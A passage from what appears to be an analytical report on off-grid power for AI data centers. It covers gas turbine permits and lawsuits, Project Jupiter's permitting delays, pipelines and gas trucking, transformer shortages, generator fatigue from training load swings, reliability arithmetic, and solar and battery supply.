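The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. SpaceX charges Anthropic about $41 million a day for computers at the two Colossus sites, so even the maximum penalty would cost less than leaving them idle. A court could also reduce the penalty, since the Act allows judges to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply. An order to shut the turbines down or fit controls before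 running them again would do far more damage.

A second company should not plan on using the same exemption. Judge Brown's decision does not bind courts in other states, but the federal turbine standard applies nationwide, and a company that copied xAI now would struggle to argue that it acted in good faith. Trailer-mounted piston engines remain an option for up to 12 months, and the federal rule counts a replacement engine's time toward the same limit.

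### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus in southern New Mexico where Oracle plans to run 1.3 GW of computers for OpenAI. It has finished buildings but no power, more than a year after its developers first applied for an air permit.

They applied on November 17, 2025, for two gas plants on the campus, called East and West, each limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a year. West alone would have had 54 truck-mounted turbines with a total capacity of 1,677 MW. In *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, Pitcock (2026) presented Oracle's case that the plants would run independently of the local grid and would not raise residents' bills.

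The state's Environment Department doubted that it could enforce limits so close to the threshold. East's limit was 248.9 tons, although the company calculated that the plant could emit 521. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, which satisfied the department but left the plants little margin. If all of West's turbines ran all year, its limit would allow only 0.015 grams per kilowatt-hour, about a seventh of the rate in the example above. Even if a third of the turbines were spares, the limit would allow only 0.023 grams.

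By March 2026 the department had received more than 7,000 public comments. It decided to hold a hearing and moved its deadline from April to July, as States Newsroom reported. On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and applied for a 2.45 GW fuel-cell plant instead, losing more than five months.

The new plant would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 92% less than the turbines and about a seventh of the major-source threshold. But fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reported projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, twice Albuquerque's, and strong opposition from lawmakers and community groups.

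The New Mexico Environment Department had a draft permit ready by July 29. The hearing officer then moved the hearing from October to September after the developers objected to the later date. Two environmental groups accused him of bias, and he stepped down, according to States Newsroom.

On August 23 the state's Supreme Court paused the whole process. *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (Bowling, 2026) links the pause to the lack of an approved pipeline to supply the plant. The court lifted the pause on September 17 and rejected an environmental group's challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

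In October, Environment Department staff noticed that some pollution estimates had doubled in recent modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026), also from Searchlight, reported that by the end of the month neither the department nor the new hearing officer would rule on whether the timetable was realistic.

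The department's deadline for a decision was November 23. Early that month, it joined the developers in asking to postpone the hearing. Gentin (2026) noted in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had not asked for a delay before. There seems to have been no decision by early December.

Some of this delay came from the developers' first design. By the deadline, the fuel-cell application had been under review for only about seven months, roughly the time Mississippi needed for a 1.2 GW turbine plant that pollutes far more. A state's willingness to approve a plant and the strength of local opposition can matter as much as the plant's pollution.

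Jupiter's gas pipeline is also late, so an earlier permit would not have given it power. Transwestern, a pipeline company, applied to federal regulators on January 29, 2026, to build a line about 18 miles long and 24 inches wide, according to the Federal Register (2026). The company was due to deliver gas by August 15, but on August 14 it moved the date to February 1, 2027. New Mexico's land commissioner had twice refused the route, citing water use and emissions, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

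Holbrook and colleagues also doubt the new date, because meeting it would require faster federal approval than any comparable certificate on record has received. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full plant in mid-2028.

### Faster permits for fuel cells

Fuel cells can shorten the permit process considerably where the state is willing. Holbrook and colleagues found that a planned 560 MW Bloom plant in Texas received its permit in 26 days, between December 19, 2025, and January 14, 2026, for a fee of $900. Texas offers standard permits with prewritten conditions, so the regulator only had to confirm that the equipment met them and that the plant was not a major source of air pollution.

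Such a permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant, because the owner can get one without a tenant, money, equipment or a gas contract. For a company that already has these things, however, the permit would take far less time than the fuel cells.

Nebius changed its plans for a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for similar reasons. It had intended to burn gas in conventional generators, but permit delays led it to switch to 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells. Nebius cited faster deployment and easier permits. It switched before committing to a design as large as Jupiter's, and its project has about an eighth of Jupiter's capacity.

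A smaller project in Hilliard, Ohio, met more resistance. The utility AEP Ohio planned 73 MW of Bloom fuel cells for an Amazon data center. The project was small enough to avoid the major-source review, but it still needed a state air permit and a separate approval for the site. The city appealed the air permit in November 2025.

### How much gas a gigawatt needs

A generator that uses 9,000 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour is about 38% efficient. A plant running at 1 GW with that efficiency produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day and burns 216 billion Btu of gas. A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,035 Btu, so the plant needs about 210 million cubic feet a day.

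Trucks can carry some of this gas while a company waits for a pipeline. Suppliers compress the gas into tanks on a trailer, drive it to the site and lower the pressure before it enters the generators. Holbrook and colleagues describe power suppliers that offer this service, which the industry calls a "virtual pipeline". The table uses a figure of 400,000 cubic feet per trailer, which is reasonable for a large modern one. Older steel trailers carry less than half as much.

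| Generator | Gas used (Btu per kWh) | Gas for 1 GW (million cubic feet a day) | Truckloads a day for 1 GW | Truckloads a day for 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 6,500 | 150 | 380 | 19 |
| Piston engines | 8,500 | 200 | 490 | 25 |
| Worked example | 9,000 | 210 | 520 | 26 |
| Small turbines | 9,800 | 230 | 570 | 28 |

In the worked example, a full trailer would have to arrive every three minutes, day and night. If each trailer made two trips a day, the company would need about 260 of them, plus drivers, filling stations and somewhere to unload many trailers at once. A snowstorm or a closed road could shut the site down within hours unless it stored a lot of gas.

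Trucks are more practical for a first phase of 50 MW, which would need about one load an hour and 13 trailers making two trips a day. A company might be able to supply 100 MW this way. Tankers of liquefied gas carry about twice as much per trip, so they could roughly double these limits if a nearby liquefaction plant had enough to spare. The gas in either kind of truck usually comes from a pipeline elsewhere, so trucking also depends on finding a supplier with spare gas.

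### Pipelines

The United States has plenty of natural gas, but a site needs a pipeline with room to carry it. Even a large pipeline next to the site may have no spare capacity because other customers have reserved it. Plant operators normally want a firm contract, which reserves the capacity to move up to a set amount of gas each day between named points. An interruptible contract is easier to get, but the pipeline company can cut deliveries when demand is high, which often happens in cold weather, when homes need gas for heating.

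Holbrook and colleagues use gas contracts to judge how serious a project is. The developers of the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas have applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but have contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW, or a seventh of that capacity. They may sign more contracts later, or may have applied for a larger permit than they expect to use.

Texas is one of the easier states in which to build a pipeline. A developer whose line stays within the state deals mainly with the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, though the line may need federal permission to cross water. Crusoe applied to build its own 16-inch line to a power plant at Abilene. Another developer, Trailblazer Infrastructure, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, roughly what a gigawatt of rented AI computers earns in four days.

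Money cannot remove every obstacle. A company building a private line in Texas cannot force a landowner to sell access, so one refusal can make it change the route. Even a short line can take well over a year. In Louisiana, ETC Tiger Pipeline is building 13 miles of 36-inch pipe for utility plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. The line needs no new compressors, but the company applied in July 2026 and expects to start deliveries in February 2028.

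| Approval or pipeline | Size | Time from application |
|---|---|---|
| Texas standard permit for fuel cells | 560 MW | 26 days |
| Air permit for Southaven's permanent turbines | 1.2 GW | About 7 months |
| Air permit for Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | Over 12 months since the first application, apparently still undecided |
| Jupiter's pipeline | 18 miles | 12 months on the current schedule; about 15 expected |
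| Hyperion's pipeline | 13 miles | 19 months planned |

Of these, only the Texas permit can be obtained in the one to three months it takes to install a rented turbine. Both pipelines would take longer than the seven months Nebius allowed for its fuel cells, and Hyperion's would take longer than many engine orders. A company in a hurry should therefore look for a gas supply first. A site with a large existing supply, such as a former power station or a factory that used a lot of gas, may need only a short connection and a new contract.

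### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents can slow a project even after a regulator approves it. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action by neighbors of the Southaven plant, who say its noise has reduced the value of their homes and their quality of life. The suit is separate from the NAACP's case over air permits, so defeating that case would not end it. An off-grid plant is especially exposed to such disputes because its engines or turbines run all day, whereas backup generators usually run only for tests and power cuts.

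Some local governments have temporarily stopped accepting data center proposals. St. Charles, Missouri, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project. A moratorium usually gives officials time to write new rules on noise, water and land use. A one-year moratorium rules out a site for a company that wants power there in six months.

A developer can respond by going somewhere else, and the move can be short, as with xAI's choice of a site just across a state line. Moving works best early on, because a company that has already bought a building, ordered transformers and signed a gas contract would have to give up some of that work or wait.

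### Other countries

The European Union regulates power plants by size as well as by pollution. A plant that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more, enough for about 20 MW of electricity, needs a full environmental permit. An operator that promises to run the plant for fewer hours may face looser limits on some emissions but still needs the permit. Regulators generally count generators on the same site together, so a company cannot avoid the permit by installing hundreds of small engines.

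Grid limits have shaped Ireland's rules more than air pollution has. The grid operator effectively stopped offering new data center connections around Dublin in the early 2020s. In December 2025 the energy regulator decided that new data centers seeking a connection must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match their demand. In the US, by contrast, developers build their own plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

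## Running without the grid and with fewer large transformers

A company that has generators, permits and gas still has to get electricity to its computers and keep it steady. If it generates the power next to the computers, it can do without the largest transformers, which take two to four years to arrive. But an off-grid site can't rely on the grid's many other power plants to keep its supply steady, and AI computers put unusual strain on generators.

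### Staying at medium voltage

A power plant beside the data center needs neither the transformers that raise the voltage at a distant power station nor the ones that lower it at the customer's substation. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled an off-grid gas site whose turbines generate at 13,000 to 19,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to 34,500 volts to carry power around the campus, and smaller ones lower it to 480 volts in the computer halls. The turbines and the campus lines both operate at what engineers call "medium voltage", between about 1,000 and 35,000 volts.

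Medium voltage is best suited to short distances because it requires large currents. In the three-phase circuits that power plants use, the current is the power divided by 1.73 times the voltage. Delivering 100 MW takes about 250 amps at 230,000 volts, 1,700 amps at 34,500 volts and 4,200 amps at 13,800 volts. A 1 GW campus at 34,500 volts would need almost 17,000 amps, far too much for one circuit, so developers split large sites into blocks. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County will have ten blocks of engines, according to Thomas.

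Stepping the voltage up to 34,500 volts can also cause a delay. A 35 MW turbine needs a transformer of the size found in a small utility substation, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait for most power transformers at more than 12 months. If the computers are close enough, a developer can skip this transformer and distribute power at the generator's own voltage. At 13,800 volts, the current is 2.5 times as high as at 34,500, so the same cable would lose 6.25 times as much power to heat. The developer has to buy much more copper to compensate, but may save a year.

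### The equipment a site still needs

A site still has to step all its power down to a few hundred volts, usually with pad-mount transformers, which sit in steel cabinets on concrete slabs near the computer halls. If each one serves 2 MW, about the size of the low-voltage sections in Newkirk and colleagues' model, a 100 MW site needs 50 and a 1 GW site needs 500, plus spares. Energy Central's *US data center electrical equipment market surges to $65B, reshaping industry dynamics* cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the largest data center companies will need nearly 9,400 pad-mount transformers in 2030, up from about 1,500 in 2025. The 500 for a single 1 GW site would be a third of the 2025 total.

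Giga Energy, which sells this kind of equipment, says that data center projects now wait more than 40 weeks for three-phase pad-mount transformers, and that buyers in a hurry are looking for other customers' canceled orders. Wood Mackenzie expects the pad-mount shortage to get worse, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Switchgear waits were about as long in mid-2025, and medium-voltage switchgear costs 50% more than in 2021. Holbrook and colleagues think that such equipment is replacing generators as the main constraint on onsite power. An onsite power plant needs the same standard products as the data center's own electrical system, which adds to the demand for them.

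Staying at medium voltage therefore cuts the wait by about 70%, from 144 weeks for a large step-up transformer to 44 weeks for switchgear. The remaining delay hardly matters to a company that waits 15 months for new engines. But a company that rents a turbine can receive it in one to three months, and could then wait most of a year for the switchgear.

Buyers have several ways to shorten this wait:

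- **Used and refurbished units.** A workshop can replace a transformer's oil and worn insulation, test it and resell it. The buyer has to find one with the right voltages and capacity, which is easier for small, fairly standard models.
- **Imports.** These are already normal for large units. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports that imports supply 80% of the large high-voltage transformers the United States uses. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He blames long waits on utilities, whose approval rules exclude less familiar manufacturers. Tarver earns 12 to 15% on each sale and the magazine could not confirm his claim, but an AI company building its own plant does have more freedom than a utility to choose an unfamiliar supplier.
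- **Prefabricated electrical rooms**, or eHouses, arrive by truck with their switchgear and controls already wired. They save work on site, but their makers need the same scarce components.
- **Solid-state transformers** use electronic switches to make the current alternate thousands of times a second, which allows a much smaller core. They can also supply the direct current that computer chips use. Heron Power, founded by the former Tesla executive Drew Baglino, is developing equipment for Nvidia servers due in 2027, according to Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. A company that needs power in the next year cannot rely on this technology.

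New factories may ease the shortage, though they need time to reach full output. Rystad expects manufacturers to add nearly 200 GW of transformer production capacity in 2026, with the largest share in the United States.

### What the grid normally supplies

**Inertia** is the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep turning at the same speed. US generators spin in step with a current that alternates 60 times a second. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the machines slow down and the frequency falls. Their stored energy fills the gap for a moment, which gives control systems time to react.

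Engineers describe inertia with a constant, H, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the machines' full output. The frequency changes at this rate:

change in Hz per second = 60 × power imbalance ÷ (2 × H × running capacity)

Suppose seven 16 MW turbines with an H of 3 seconds supply a site whose demand drops by 20 MW. The frequency rises by 60 × 20 ÷ (2 × 3 × 112), or about 1.8 Hz per second. Protection systems disconnect generators when the frequency strays by more than a few hertz, so the plant has only a second or two to respond. On a grid with 100 GW of similar machines running, the same drop would raise the frequency by 0.002 Hz per second.

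**Fault current** is the surge that flows into a short circuit. Circuit breakers use it to distinguish a dangerous fault from a heavy load. Holbrook and colleagues say engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault, while the electronics in batteries, solar plants and fuel cells limit those sources to 1.2 to 2 times. If a site normally draws 4,200 amps, its turbines could send at least 21,000 amps into a short circuit, but batteries of the same capacity might send only 5,000. An ordinary breaker might not detect the fault at that current, and the cable could keep burning.

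**Spare capacity** on the grid comes from thousands of other power plants. An off-grid site has to buy its own spare generators and keep some of them running, because a cold turbine takes 5 to 20 minutes to reach full output.

The grid can also survive sudden changes that would shut down a small plant. On July 22, 2026, a fault on one high-voltage line in Dominion Energy's area led about 3,800 MW of demand to switch to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such event PJM had experienced and thought the customers' equipment had probably reacted to the dip in voltage. If computers at an off-grid site reacted the same way to a short circuit, the plant could lose its whole load at once. Its turbines would speed up, and their protection systems would probably shut them down.

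### How AI training damages generators

When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power use rises and falls together. Newkirk and colleagues use a group of eight Nvidia H100 chips that draws 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at its peak. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 such groups, so if each group changes its draw by 1 kW at the same moment, the total changes by 12.5 MW.

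This matches Elon Musk's account in August 2024 of the first Colossus data center, where he described power shifts of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Tesla (2025) quotes that conversation in a presentation to Texas's grid operator. Google engineers have reported swings of tens of megawatts on their training clusters.

Some estimates for newer sites are much higher. Baglino told Malik that a 1 GW data center may briefly use 1.5 GW. Shannon Miller, whose company Mainspring Energy works on private power systems, said half the demand of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds. Baglino and Miller both sell products for such sites, so a buyer should check these figures against measurements from its own computers.

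These swings in load twist the shaft between the turbine and the generator. When the load jumps, the generator suddenly becomes harder to turn while the turbine keeps pushing as before, so the shaft twists slightly. Every shaft has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth. If the load swings at one of them, each swing adds to the last, and the metal slowly cracks from fatigue.

Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, propose a way to keep these swings within safe limits. They calculate how much each generator's output can vary without using up too much of its shaft's life. They then work out how much of a data center's swing reaches each generator, and use the results to choose sites and set limits on the swings. Many generators share the strain on a large grid, but an off-grid plant's own generators take all of it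 unless batteries or other equipment buffer the swings.

Colossus 1 seems to have suffered this kind of damage. Holbrook and colleagues write that matching its turbines to the computers proved harder than expected, and that the swings wore out the shafts. One of Malik's sources said the turbines had developed cracks and that xAI installed batteries to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to Malik's questions. Several people Malik interviewed said cranks had also broken off small gas engines at other data centers.

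### Smoothing the load

Generators can follow slow changes in load but not fast ones. The equipment maker Vertiv modeled one site and found that the load reaching the site's generators could change by only about 1% per second, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*. For a 100 MW site, that is 1 MW per second. The load at Colossus 1 swung by 10 to 20 MW in a fraction of a second, and other equipment has to absorb changes that generators can't follow.

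| Equipment | What it does | How long it can help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in server racks | Smooth the fastest swings | Very briefly | Cut peak demand by 30% at most in Nvidia's test |
| Batteries | Absorb or supply power within milliseconds | Usually 2–4 hours | Supply little fault current and can wear out quickly |
| Flywheels | Store energy in a heavy spinning wheel | 5–30 seconds | Run down long before a cold turbine can start |
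| Synchronous condensers | Add inertia and fault current, and steady the voltage | Seconds | Cannot replace a failed generator |
| Spare generators | Replace a failed generator | As long as they have fuel | Turbines need 5–20 minutes to start from cold |

A synchronous condenser is a generator with no engine attached. It draws a little power to keep spinning, and its rotor resists sudden changes in frequency. Pandey and colleagues report that VoltaGrid combines synchronous condensers with its gas engines, and that the engine maker Bergen sells flywheels with some of its machines.

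Batteries have become the usual choice for large AI sites. xAI first installed 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries at Colossus 1, and Thomas reports that it had 324 MW by May 2025. Williams plans to pair a 350 MW gas plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, with 339 MW of batteries that could supply its full output for almost two hours. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, another power supplier, said its data center customers buy, on average, about half as much battery power as gas capacity.

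Tesla reports cutting fast load variations by more than 70% in selected tests. A 70% cut would reduce a 20 MW swing to 6 MW, but the load would still change too fast for generators limited to 1 MW per second. A developer would probably need to smooth the load inside the server racks as well.

Constant use also wears out batteries. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, told Malik that some operators have had to replace stabilizing batteries after months or even weeks. In Vertiv's tests, an undersized bank soon ran out of charge, while one with twice as many cabinets kept working. Buying extra batteries at the start may therefore be cheaper than replacing a small bank.

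Software can also reduce the swings by giving chips meaningless calculations during pauses. Meta's engineers wrote a command for this called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". SemiAnalysis estimates that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site. That is well under 1% of the site's income from renting out its computers, so a company waiting for batteries could use this method from the first day.

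Fuel cells have no heavy shaft to crack, but they respond slowly to changes in load. Bloom Energy says its fuel cells need no extra equipment to handle load swings, but industry contacts told Holbrook and colleagues that Bloom uses about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. Supercapacitors store small amounts of energy and release it very fast. At that ratio, Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of them, 28 times the largest existing example.

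### How many spare turbines a site needs

Suppose a data center needs 100 MW at all times and uses 16 MW turbines. It needs seven, because six would produce only 96 MW. If each turbine works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, all seven will be working only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

With ten turbines, the site has enough power as long as no more than three are out of service. The probability of this is the sum of four cases:

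| Turbines out of service | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95¹⁰ | 59.87% |
| 1 | 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ | 31.51% |
| 2 | 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ | 7.46% |
| 3 | 120 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁷ | 1.05% |
| **3 or fewer** | | **99.9%** |

The numbers 10, 45 and 120 count the ways to pick one, two or three failed turbines out of ten. The first spare turbines help far more than later ones:

| Turbines installed | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Time with full power | Hours short per year |
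|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 69.8% | 2,640 |
| 8 | 128 | 94.3% | 500 |
| 9 | 144 | 99.2% | 73 |
| 10 | 160 | 99.9% | 9 |
| 11 | 176 | 99.99% | 1 |

The site needs less spare capacity with smaller machines, because each failure removes less power. With 4 MW engines of the same reliability, it needs 25 running, and installing 31 would give it full power 99.93% of the time. That is 124 MW of engines instead of 160 MW of turbines.

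The operator should normally run eight of the ten turbines at about 78% of full output. If one fails, the other seven can supply 112 MW, and batteries cover the few seconds those turbines need to increase their output. If only seven were running, a failure would leave the site 4 MW short until a spare started.

Hot weather reduces the margin. Occam Edge cites manufacturers' data showing that turbines lose 5 to 10% of their output for every 18 °F above 59 °F. If the turbines lose 15% on a 95 °F afternoon, each produces 13.6 MW and the site needs eight instead of seven. The chance of having enough power then falls to 98.8%, at the time of day when cooling systems use the most power.

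### Failures that stop every machine at once

The calculation assumes that the turbines fail independently, but all ten may depend on the same gas pipeline, control system or main switchgear. If the gas stops for one day a year, the site has no power for 24 hours, however many turbines it has. Total time without full power rises from 9 hours a year to 33, and availability falls from 99.9% to about 99.6%. An eleventh turbine would recover only eight of those hours.

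Gas plants on the grid often fail together in extreme weather. During the worst hours of Winter Storm Uri, the grid operator SPP's gas plants delivered only 43% of the capacity that planners had counted on, according to SPP figures presented by Goggin (2026). PJM now credits simple-cycle gas turbines with 67% of their nameplate capacity because so many have failed together when demand was high. An off-grid site in the same storm could not draw power from other plants.

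A second pipeline or stored fuel reduces this risk. The ten-turbine site burns about 23 million cubic feet of gas a day, so one day's reserve would take around 29 tanker loads of liquefied gas. Many developers instead buy diesel generators, which protect against failure of the turbine plant as well as loss of the gas supply.

Vantage Data Centers has run its VA2 data center in Sterling, Virginia, entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The turbines total 132 MW and serve up to 96 MW of computers, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*. If cooling and losses add a fifth to that load, the site needs seven of the eight turbines at full load.

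The turbines stopped on July 16, 2026. The diesel generators ran for almost 24 hours, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. Vantage confirmed a power failure but did not explain it. Because the whole plant shut down, a shared fault is more likely than several separate ones. If this was the only failure in the plant's first ten months, the turbines were available about 99.7% of the time.

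Few other sites have published useful figures. Occam Edge reviewed twelve AI projects that will rely mainly on onsite power and found no complete plan for surviving an equipment failure at any of them, though most were not yet running.

| Site | Reported reliability | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US grid | 99.93% over ten years | Average, with wide local differences |
| Agnew gold mine, Australia | 99.99% | A steadier load than AI training, and a mature plant with several kinds of generator |
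| Crusoe and Redwood's solar and battery site, Nevada | 99.2% over seven months | Small, with the grid as backup |
| Vantage VA2, Virginia | About 99.7% at best for the turbines | Inferred from one reported failure |
| Some AI data centers | Close to 80% | One unnamed person in finance, and the sites may not be off-grid |

The Agnew figure comes from Occam Edge and shows that an off-grid plant can match the grid, but it is weak evidence about a plant assembled in a few months from rented machines. An uptime of 80% would mean more than 1,700 hours of downtime a year, far more than occasional turbine failures would cause at a site with a few spares. If the 80% figure is accurate, those data centers probably have design faults, wear from load swings, or cooling problems.

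Axios reported that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had gone offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. Even with enough generators, a data center can lose power or overheat because of faults in other equipment.

### Work that can stop and restart

A company training a model regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints. If the power fails, it restarts from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then. Training clusters already stop often for other reasons, so a few power failures a year would add little disruption. Occam Edge cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Nearly all came from ordinary hardware and software faults, and Meta still got more than 90% of the possible training time.

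A company that answers users' requests has less freedom, because an outage immediately stops its service. It can send requests to another data center with spare computers, but a company short of power probably has few. This is one reason developers first use off-grid sites for training. Pandey and colleagues note that xAI in Memphis and Crusoe in Abilene did without diesel backup for this reason, and planned to make the sites suitable for serving users once they had grid power.

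Training can also continue on less power. In Microsoft's tests on older servers, limiting the chips' speed cut peak power by 22% and performance by about 10%. At the 100 MW site, a similar reduction in power would let five turbines carry the load. The operator could then buy eight turbines instead of ten, and at least five would be working 99.96% of the time. The site would run at reduced speed for about 500 hours a year and lose less than 1% of its yearly computing.

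Reliability requirements can vary even for a single customer. Microsoft says its Fairwater site in Atlanta can reach 99.99% availability on grid power without backup generators for its AI chips. But it requires 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, for a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas. The developer, Joulent, told Malik that the extra engineering had delayed the first power from 2027 to 2028.

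### Electricians and other scarce workers

All this equipment needs people to install and test it. Electricians account for about 30% of the working hours at a data center site, and Holbrook and colleagues expect their share to approach 40% by 2030. An onsite power plant requires even more electricians. Piston engines also require millwrights, who install and align heavy machinery, and combined-cycle plants require specialist pipe welders.

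The power plant accounts for a fairly small share of the workforce. Holbrook and colleagues cite a 546 MW combined-cycle plant in California that had 283 workers on site at its peak, and a 1,875 MW plant in Ohio that had nearly 1,000. Both needed about one worker for every 2 MW. A gigawatt campus would therefore need about 500 people for its plant, or a fifth to a quarter of its total workforce. A single well-funded company could hire that many by paying more than its rivals, but that would not work for the industry as a whole.

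Factory assembly helps more than higher pay does. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that moving electrical and mechanical work into a factory cuts on-site labor by about 63%. Some suppliers, including Bloom and ProEnergy, also provide their own installation crews, so the buyer doesn't have to find them.

Engineers who can make a mix of generators, batteries and breakers work together are harder to replace. They set the controls for each site and test how the plant responds when a turbine fails or the computers suddenly stop. Buying one type of generator and copying a design that already works reduces this work. A company that takes whatever machines it can find may get them sooner, but it needs more of these engineers and more time for testing.

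## Solar and batteries

A solar-powered site needs no pipeline and releases no air pollution, so it avoids two of the delays that hold up gas plants. Factories also make far more panels and batteries than turbines. But panels produce nothing at night. To get steady power from them, a company needs panels rated at about four times its load, a very large battery, and usually gas generators for cloudy weather.

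Solar panels turn sunlight into direct current, which flows one way. Lithium-ion batteries store the energy by moving lithium from one electrode to the other, and release it when the lithium moves back. Inverters convert the direct current into the alternating current that the rest of the site uses. The batteries and inverters can also smooth swings in AI computers' power demand, but they supply little current into a short circuit.

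### Factory supply

*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, from the International Energy Agency research program IEA PVPS, estimates that the world installed 698 GW of solar in 2025, including about 90 GW based on expert estimates. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to pv Europe.

Figures for batteries are less recent. BloombergNEF forecast that the world would add 92 GW of batteries in 2025, able to store 247 GWh. For 2024, China's energy regulator reported 42 GW of additions, and the US Energy Information Administration reported about 10 GW.

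| | Solar added in 2025 | Total solar | Battery additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 664–698 GW | About 3,000 GW | 92 GW forecast for 2025 |
| China | 382–415 GW | 1,464 GW | 42 GW in 2024 |
| United States | Less than 46 GW | 268 GW | 10 GW in 2024, now over 20 GW a year |

The higher estimate for China and both national totals come from IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026). China's official figures are lower.

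Solar panel and battery factories have a lot of spare capacity. The International Energy Agency expected the world's solar panel factories to reach a capacity of over 1,100 GW a year by the end of 2024. BloombergNEF put the capacity of battery cell factories at 3,100 GWh a year, more than two and a half times that year's demand.

Demand for panels has since fallen. China installed 110.83 GW in the first nine months of 2026, down 53.9% from the same period in 2025, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). That drop of about 129 GW is nearly three times what the United States installed in all of 2025. SolarPower Europe had forecast a drop of only 24% for the full year. PV Tech reports that panels are so cheap that many leading Chinese makers lose money selling them.

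*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* estimates that AI data centers will need 100 GW of new power by 2030. Supplying all of it with solar would take 400 GW of panels, assuming they average 25% of their nameplate capacity. At the 2025 rate, the world installs that many panels in about seven months, which is faster than any gas turbine maker could supply the same power.

### US tariffs and rules

US trade restrictions make it hard for American buyers to get the cheapest Chinese panels. The United States has charged a 50% duty on Chinese solar cells since September 2024. In 2025 it added steep duties on panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where Chinese companies had moved production. Customs officers can also hold shipments that they suspect contain materials made with forced labor in China's Xinjiang region, which delays delivery and raises the buyer's costs. US factories could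 assemble more than 50 GW of panels a year by early 2025, but they imported most of the cells.

One US duty on Chinese batteries rose from 7.5% to 25% at the start of 2026. If imported equipment makes up half of a $336 million storage purchase, a 25% duty adds $42 million, about two weeks of revenue from renting out 100 MW of AI computers.

A tax law passed in July 2025 also limits the federal tax credit for solar projects, typically worth 30% of their cost. Projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, must be running by the end of 2027 to receive it, so a company that starts in December 2026 has about a year to qualify. Losing the credit on $447 million of panels would cost the company $134 million, or about six weeks of rental revenue. Batteries remain eligible for longer, but not if too much of their content is Chinese. These rules raise the price of a solar plant, but they would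 rarely stop a rich company from building one.

### How quickly crews can build

The best-known fast battery project is Hornsdale in South Australia, which could supply 100 MW and store 129 MWh. Elon Musk promised that Tesla would finish it within 100 days of signing the contract or provide it free. It was running on December 1, 2017, 63 days after the 100-day period began. However, Tesla had installed about half of the batteries before that period began, and the state had chosen the company in early July, so the full project took closer to five months.

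Battery containers arrive assembled and tested, so crews mainly have to set them on foundations and connect them. The 176 Tesla units planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, hold 678 MWh, or almost 4 MWh each. At that size, 1.6 GWh takes about 415 units.

Solar panels take more work to install because they cover so much ground. A 400 MW plant has around 670,000 panels of 600 watts each, and crews have to survey the land, drive posts, attach the panels and lay cables. Enough crews can do this very quickly. Chinese companies connected about 93 GW of solar in May 2025, just before less favorable pricing rules took effect, though they had started much of that work months earlier.

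| Project | Size | Time | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsdale, Australia, 2017 | 129 MWh of batteries | 63 days from signing; about 5 months from selection | Half installed before signing |
| Crusoe and Redwood, Nevada, 2025 | 12 MW of solar, 63 MWh of batteries | Just under 4 months | Small, on Redwood's own campus |
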